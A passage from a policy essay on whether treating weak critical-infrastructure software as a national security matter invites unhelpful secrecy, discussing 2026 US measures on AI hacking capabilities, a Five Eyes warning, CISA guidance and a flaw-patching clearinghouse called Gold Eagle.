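One objection is that calling weak software a national security matter invites secrecy and restrictions that do little to improve it. Two recent American measures give the objection some support, since neither improved the software at any waterworks. An executive order of 2 June directed the NSA and CISA to use classified tests to judge which AI models have dangerous hacking abilities, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. Ten days later, a government export order led to the withdrawal of a model that some organisations were using to find and fix software flaws.

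Calling weak software a national security matter can also exaggerate the danger. On 22 June, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models capable of serious attacks would be widely available within months. On 2 December, the US government wrote in a statement urging companies to modernise their encryption that advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) reports. The two statements concern somewhat different dangers, but an operator with a small budget could reasonably wonder how urgently to act.

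But security agencies have also used the national security label for practical engineering. The joint principles on operational technology are public. CISA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), written with the NSA and two defence research bodies, treats the government's poor understanding of its own software as a security problem and calls for better ways to analyse that software. The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws. According to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, the White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle, which also gives companies wider access to advanced models.

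Some secrecy is also necessary, because publishing the details of a flaw in a pump controller before its owners can patch it would help attackers most. The objection therefore applies most to restrictions on who may use a model and least to public guidance, funding and patching. A government could answer much of the objection by publishing results. For example, Gold Eagle could report how many flaws it receives and how many operators have fixed them, without describing any that an attacker could still use.
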